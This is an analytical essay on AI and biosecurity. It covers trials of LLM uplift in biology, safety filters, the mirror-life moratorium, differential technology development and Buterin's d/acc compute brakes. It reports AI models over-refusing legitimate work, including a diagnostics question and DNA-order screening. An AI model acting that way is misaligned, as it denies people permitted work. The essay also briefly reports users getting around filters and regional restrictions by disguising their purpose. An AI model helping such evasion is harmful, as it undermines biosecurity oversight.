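In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology to solve hard biology problems on a computer. Answers by people using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as answers by people with only the internet. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question.

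*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, found much less benefit from AI. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI. They worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further on average, and more of them grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), but chance could explain that difference. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

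So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The results do show that written tests are a poor guide to laboratory work, because OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

The models have also improved since the 2025 trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat logs and notebooks from one of its tasks. Sixty people with AI had requested materials for the task. Of these, 31 used the wrong materials or the wrong method, often after bad advice from the AI, and 12 of the other 29 succeeded. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably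 too high, since people who spot bad advice may also be better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made the mistakes examined in the paper, so the 2025 trial is weak evidence that AI is harmless now.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial of whether the company's new model gave 20 novices more help in planning the reconstruction of a virus than another model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection found no significant difference and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because a trial of 20 people could easily miss a large effect and this one involved no laboratory work.

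Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A contributor to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will help experts first, and that this matters more for existential risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, the danger comes from fewer people, but they are harder to tell apart from honest scientists.

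### Blocked questions

AI companies mostly rely on filters that block dangerous questions and on monitoring that lets them close suspicious accounts. The filters used to be weak. About 90% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. Hong's team switched the filters off for its trial.

Companies have since tightened the filters, and researchers complain that they now block ordinary work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking several models about a method for finding microbes in patients' samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The company's previous model answered, as did the leading open models, one of them for five cents. A molecular biologist graded the answers and gave the best open models higher marks than the older Claude. The test had only one question and one grader,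 but if open models are just as useful, a filter on a closed model delays honest scientists and hardly inconveniences an attacker.

Filters can even hinder biosecurity. Acelas and colleagues had to leave several OpenAI and Anthropic models out of their study because the models kept refusing to help screen customers ordering DNA.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 shows how hard the judgement is. The company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days and described five in detail, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). The users in those five cases were working scientists who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised their purpose. One wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic could not tell whether any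 of them meant harm.

The best reply to the complaints is to verify scientists once and then relax the filters for them, as DNA suppliers do with known customers. That would help people at large universities most. A student or a small company in a poor country might find it much harder to prove they are legitimate.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use left-handed DNA and right-handed amino acids. Nobody has made one, but a few laboratories began working towards it.

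In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that researchers should stop trying to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The organisms that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise it either, and it could spread widely. The scientists thought that building one would take at least another decade. They recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to do so unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe.

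Open Philanthropy supported the group's work, and a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has since organised international meetings. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating them.

Some chemists object that the warning could frighten funders away from useful research. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory has built large mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that work on mirror molecules should continue. The body breaks such molecules down slowly, so they could serve as long-lasting drugs. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

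The *Science* group agrees with Zhu about mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. The disagreement is about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, a copy of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Some supporters of a moratorium would stop before building one, which would block a lot more useful work than banning only mirror cells.

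Ellington's comparison with cybercrime is weaker, because society could tolerate some cybercrime while it improved its defences, but people might never get rid of a mirror bacterium that established itself in soil and oceans. Nobody has observed such an organism, but the warning rests on a detailed explanation, which is what Deutsch asks of a forecast. If immunologists and ecologists refute that explanation, governments can lift the ban.

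### Why mirror-life researchers accepted a limit

| Restriction | How narrow it is | Useful work it blocks | Whether people could reverse the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Software checks every order, but staff examine only the few it flags | Very little, apart from delays for pathogen researchers | A supplier can refuse an order, but nobody can recall a virus that is spreading |
| Limits on data | A small share of biological data | Some vaccine and outbreak research, depending on how fast the vetting is | Nobody can recall data after others have copied it |
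| Filters on AI models | Any question that looks dangerous, including many that aren't | Possibly a lot of ordinary biology | A company can fix a model it hosts, but not copies of an open one |
| Ban on mirror organisms | One kind of organism that nobody can make yet | Almost none now, though it may rule out cheaper drugs later | Probably not, if the organism spread in the wild |

Several scientists who co-wrote the 2024 warning about mirror cells had worked towards creating them. One, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had a federal grant for the work and gave up the goal after talking to experts on immunity and ecology. Researchers had often assumed that a mirror cell would be harmless because it would interact so little with ordinary life, but the experts convinced Adamala that this lack of interaction could make it dangerous. Scientists seldom campaign against their own projects,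 so this warning is stronger evidence than the same warning from a lifelong opponent of the research.

The mirror-life scientists also had less to lose than the virologists whose projects the government suspended in 2025. No company sold mirror bacteria, no patient depended on them, and the scientists could continue most of their other research. They helped write the proposal, which named the organism that they thought nobody should build, whereas the federal rules on pathogens are much vaguer. The mirror-life agreement doesn't show that AI developers would be equally willing to accept a slowdown, because they would have to hold back products that already earn them billions of dollars.

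## Speeding up some technologies and holding back others

The mirror-life scientists gave up one goal and kept most of their research. Some longtermists and techno-optimists want the rest of the world to be similarly selective, speeding up inventions that protect people and holding back the few that endanger everyone. The progress and abundance movements care more about removing rules that stop people from building things, and their members disagree about whether this should extend to AI.

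### The order of inventions

Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in the same 2002 paper in which he wrote that existential risks leave no chance to learn from errors. He thought nobody could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

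In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from inventions to ideas, so that research on controlling AI would come before research on making it more capable. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come late enough for people to learn to control it, but before some other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. His reason was that a superintelligence under human control could protect people from nanotechnology, while the reverse would not be true.

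Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford published a more practical version in 2022. They look for three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make an accident less likely, defensive technologies limit the damage, and substitutes do the same job with less danger, as when solar panels replace coal.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and the defence against it in ten. Each year without the defence carries a 1% chance of catastrophe.

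| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years without defence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Delay everything by three years | Year 8 | Year 13 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Delay only the dangerous technology by three years | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Bring only the defence forward by three years | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Double the pace of everything | Year 2.5 | Year 5 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
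| Double the pace of the dangerous technology only | Year 2.5 | Year 10 | 7.5 | 7.3% |

Delaying everything postpones the danger without reducing it. Doubling the pace of everything helps, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, but only if defences speed up as much as the dangers do.

Unlike holding the danger back, bringing the defence forward doesn't delay any cures, and one donor can pay for it without persuading China or a rival company to cooperate. But the defence may come too late. If the danger were two years away, a defence that arrived in year 7 instead of year 10 would still leave people exposed for five years.

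### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, renamed this idea d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, in his 2023 essay. He added that the "d" could also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, said the essay had won praise from two camps that were at odds over AI.

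Buterin wants to speed up defences of four kinds:

- Physical defences include local power supplies and satellite internet. He thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than from the explosions.
- Biological defences include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, cheap tests and vaccines that people can make locally.
- Computer defences include secure chips and cryptography. One technique lets people prove that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.
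- Information defences include prediction markets and X's Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree both find it helpful.

He prefers defences that don't depend on a central authority. He argues that Switzerland's mountains helped it stay free, while people who are easy to attack tend to accept a protector, who may then become a tyrant. He also argues that the authority can be the source of the danger, pointing out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and that government-funded research may have started the pandemic.

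Buterin also ran nine small online polls about who should control very advanced AI. In each one, most respondents preferred delaying it ten years for everyone to letting any one company, government or international body monopolize it. His followers are not typical of the public, but the results are evidence that techno-optimists do not always prefer speed.

Decentralised defence has a funding problem. An office that filters its air pays the full cost, but many of the people this protects from infection never enter the building, so each office will buy less filtering than would be best for everyone. Buterin accepts this and has spent years designing ways to fund such projects without leaving the choice to a few officials. Balvi, a fund he helped create after a cryptocurrency windfall, pays for research on airborne disease and requires that the results be open to everyone.

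### His emergency brakes

Buterin thought the best criticism of his essay came from AI safety researchers. They replied that if artificial general intelligence was only three years away, there would be no time to build all these defences, so governments would have to slow the dangerous technologies too. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he sets out which rules he could support.

He starts with liability rules, which don't need a threshold that goes out of date. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. He would make users liable first, because they decide how to use an AI system, and then the companies that provide or develop it, because they have more money.

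His more unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every power company and laboratory a reason to secure its computers. But the rule could be harsh on a small hospital that had taken reasonable care. It also has the main weakness of all liability rules, which is that nobody can pay for a large enough disaster.

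If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would add a small security device to every industrial AI chip, but home computers would be exempt. To keep running, a chip would need a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off civilian data centres and leave military ones running.

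This design deals with one of the worst problems of an ordinary pause, which is that governments would exempt their own armed forces. But it also gives any one of the three bodies the power to stop most of the world's AI, including systems hospitals had come to rely on. That is a lot of central control for a philosophy whose supporters distrust it, even though the bodies could only stop the chips, not direct them. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the device out. Buterin relies on random inspections to prevent this, so the United States and China would still have to let inspectors in.

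He calls both measures stopgaps because he thinks whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. If chips kept improving at their 2006 to 2021 rate, the same money would buy only four times as much computing power after five years, so his estimate depends mostly on better algorithms.

He hopes people would use the time to build defences against the ways AI might take over. Computer security would make hacking harder, biological defences would limit an engineered plague, and better ways to check information would protect people from manipulation. These defences would help less if people gave AI control willingly, because there would be no attacker to keep out. A company might, for example, put an AI system in charge because it makes more money.

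### Progress studies

In their 2019 essay, Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards. They proposed a new field that would resemble medicine more than biology, because it would aim to produce more progress as well as understand it. Researchers might, for instance, compare ways of funding science and persuade governments to adopt the best one.

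The essay did not address extinction, which people in the field disagree about. In *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present and concludes that societies should pursue economic growth, provided they respect human rights and keep civilisation stable. He argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the effects of a change as large as AI, and that people should go ahead with it. Like the Popperian argument, this argument gives no reason to think that the effects will be survivable.

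Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, calls himself a "solutionist". He thinks both complacent optimists and defeatist pessimists fail to solve problems, and he counts safety as a kind of progress. In 2023 he suggested asking how careful people have to be with a technology, on a scale from one that nobody can use safely to one that even a malicious person can't use to do serious harm. Someone with this view can want far more technology overall and still want an AI company to prove that its next model is safe.

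### Abundance and AI risk

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's 2025 book *Abundance* argues that Americans have chosen many of their shortages. Rents are high partly because cities forbid blocks of flats on much of their land. Environmental laws from the 1970s did a lot of good, but opponents of a solar farm can now use them to delay it. In 2008 Californians voted to help pay for a fast railway between Los Angeles and San Francisco. It was due to open in 2020 but has not yet opened. Each hearing, study and right to sue may have a sensible purpose, but together they give almost any determined group a way to stop a project.

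The book's main argument doesn't imply that AI should go faster, although its opening scene describes a future made rich by AI, as The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* points out. A block of flats mostly affects people nearby, and the usual complaint is that they have too much power to stop it. An AI model that escaped control could harm people everywhere, and developers can release a model without a public hearing. Klein wrote in 2023 that people would have to either adapt to AI much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow it down. Thompson is enthusiastic about AI but has also written about its downsides.

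The two causes overlap on electricity. Faster permits for power lines would help people heat their homes cheaply, but would also help companies build data centres. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the abundance agenda a "very convenient tool" for large AI companies that want more energy. Someone who wants cheap power and slower AI would therefore need to support a separate limit on AI.

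### Longtermist money for growth

Longtermist donors have funded efforts to promote growth as well as caution. The FTX Future Fund, an explicitly longtermist fund that MacAskill advised, listed economic growth among its interests in 2022, before its founder's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Coefficient Giving, which has long funded work on AI risk, uses its abundance fund to support housing reform, clean energy, faster science, and the progress and abundance movements. It also funds work on clinical trial reform, which could reduce the number of lives lost if AI is delayed. Collison supplied half of the abundance fund's $120 million, according to The New Republic.

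This spending is evidence against the claim that longtermist donors want society to stand still, but it doesn't show that they support growth for longtermist reasons. Coefficient Giving's stated reason for the fund is that growth has greatly improved living standards, a reason that someone with no view about the far future could accept.

### The abundance movement's split in 2026

Part of the abundance movement treats AI as one of its causes. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, lists AI among its five core policy areas. The New Republic judged from the schedule that AI received about as much attention as housing at the Abundance 2025 conference. In February 2026 Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle, launched a group aligned with the movement.

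Others in the abundance movement want to keep AI out of it. When someone asked Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, for the movement's position on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." Even the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that has collected pro-AI statements by abundance writers, accepts that some supporters care only about housing.

A third group worries about catastrophe. Matthew Yglesias, who has spent over a decade arguing for more housing, has also written and spoken about AI safety since 2021, including in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026). A week after that piece appeared, Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, complained about calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence and blamed them on an aversion to risk and disruption. His complaint suggests that not everyone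 who favours abundance also favours faster AI.

Data centres complicate the disagreement. Local opponents have blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars through the same hearings, air quality rules and lawsuits that abundance writers criticise. The New Republic argues that these disputes show why such procedures are necessary. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI started running a data centre without going through the permit process, and some city council members didn't know what the company was doing.

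The Memphis case is a good reason to enforce pollution rules, but local vetoes are a poor way to make AI safer. A company that loses a dispute in one county can build in another. The county also has no way to tell whether the computers will train a dangerous model or help doctors read scans. People who want to slow AI down would do better to support rules on the models themselves.

### Can anyone tell defence from attack?

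A program that finds flaws in software helps companies repair them and criminals exploit them. Buterin accepts that the categories will be imperfect, but says people find "freedom" a useful idea even though they argue about what it includes. However, general-purpose AI can speed up almost every kind of attack and defence, so it isn't a borderline case.

Speeding up both attack and defense can still change the balance between them. In a 2019 paper, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed that equal improvements can favor attackers at first and defenders later. The next table applies their reasoning to a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for flaws separately, and defenders repair every flaw they find.

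| Share of the flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attackers find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of them, with defenders fixing the ones they find. An AI model that raised both rates to 50% would make the program much less safe, while a later model that raised both to 99% would make it almost secure. AI companies can help by giving software makers each new model before selling it to everyone else. If this let defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers still found 50%, attackers could exploit only five.

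Defence is harder in biology than in software. A company can send a software fix to a billion phones overnight, but nobody can vaccinate a billion people that quickly. Defenders also have no short list of possible pathogens to work through.

Critics also doubt that planners can choose the order of discoveries. The history of mRNA vaccines supports them in part. Katalin Karikó, whose work made the vaccines possible, struggled for years to win grants, and her university demoted her in 1995. Yet in 2013, seven years before Covid, the Pentagon's research agency offered Moderna up to $25 million to develop mRNA medicines against infectious diseases. Funders seem to be bad at recognising an important idea early, but they can help once its use is fairly clear. That is enough to speed up a known defence, but holding back research in case it turns out to be dangerous requires much more foresight.

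### Testing the idea on indoor air

Cleaner indoor air is one of Buterin's favourite defences. In his story set in 2042, filters, ventilation, masks and pocket virus detectors stop a disease that might otherwise have been five times worse than Covid. Whether funders should speed up such a technology depends on what it protects against and what else it could enable.

Suppose each person with a new virus would infect 2.5 others. If 70% of infections happen through indoor air, and filters prevent 60% of those, each person infects 1.45 others instead. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases then produces about 4,100 new cases in its tenth round of infection, compared with 950,000 without filters. The outbreak is still growing, and to stop that growth people would have to prevent almost a third of the remaining infections by wearing masks or staying at home. If the filters prevented only 20% of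 indoor infections, the tenth round would bring about 210,000 cases.

The true figure is uncertain. Julii Brainard and colleagues reviewed 32 studies in 2023 and found no strong evidence that treating the air reduces infections in real buildings. Filters in offices and schools can't stop people from infecting their families at home, and they do nothing about diseases that spread through mosquitoes or food.

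Air filters work without anyone knowing which virus is in the air, so they could help against a natural flu, a laboratory leak or a deliberate attack. They also give an attacker almost no help, because anyone can already buy one and improving them doesn't show anyone how to make a pathogen. This puts them near the safe end of Crawford's scale.

Vaccine platforms, which let scientists make many vaccines by changing one component, have better evidence behind them but more potential for misuse. Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz compared several platforms in 2021. Some use a harmless virus to carry the vaccine into the body, and people can become immune to the carrier. Research on getting around that immunity might also help someone design a dangerous virus that evades immunity. mRNA vaccines don't need a carrier virus, so they are a safer substitute.

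Buterin's plan to make vaccines in any modern medical facility could also put equipment for producing genetic material in thousands of places that DNA screening would then have to cover. A funder could reasonably back mRNA vaccines now and pay for large trials of air filters in schools and care homes, but wait for better safeguards before putting vaccine-making machines in every hospital.
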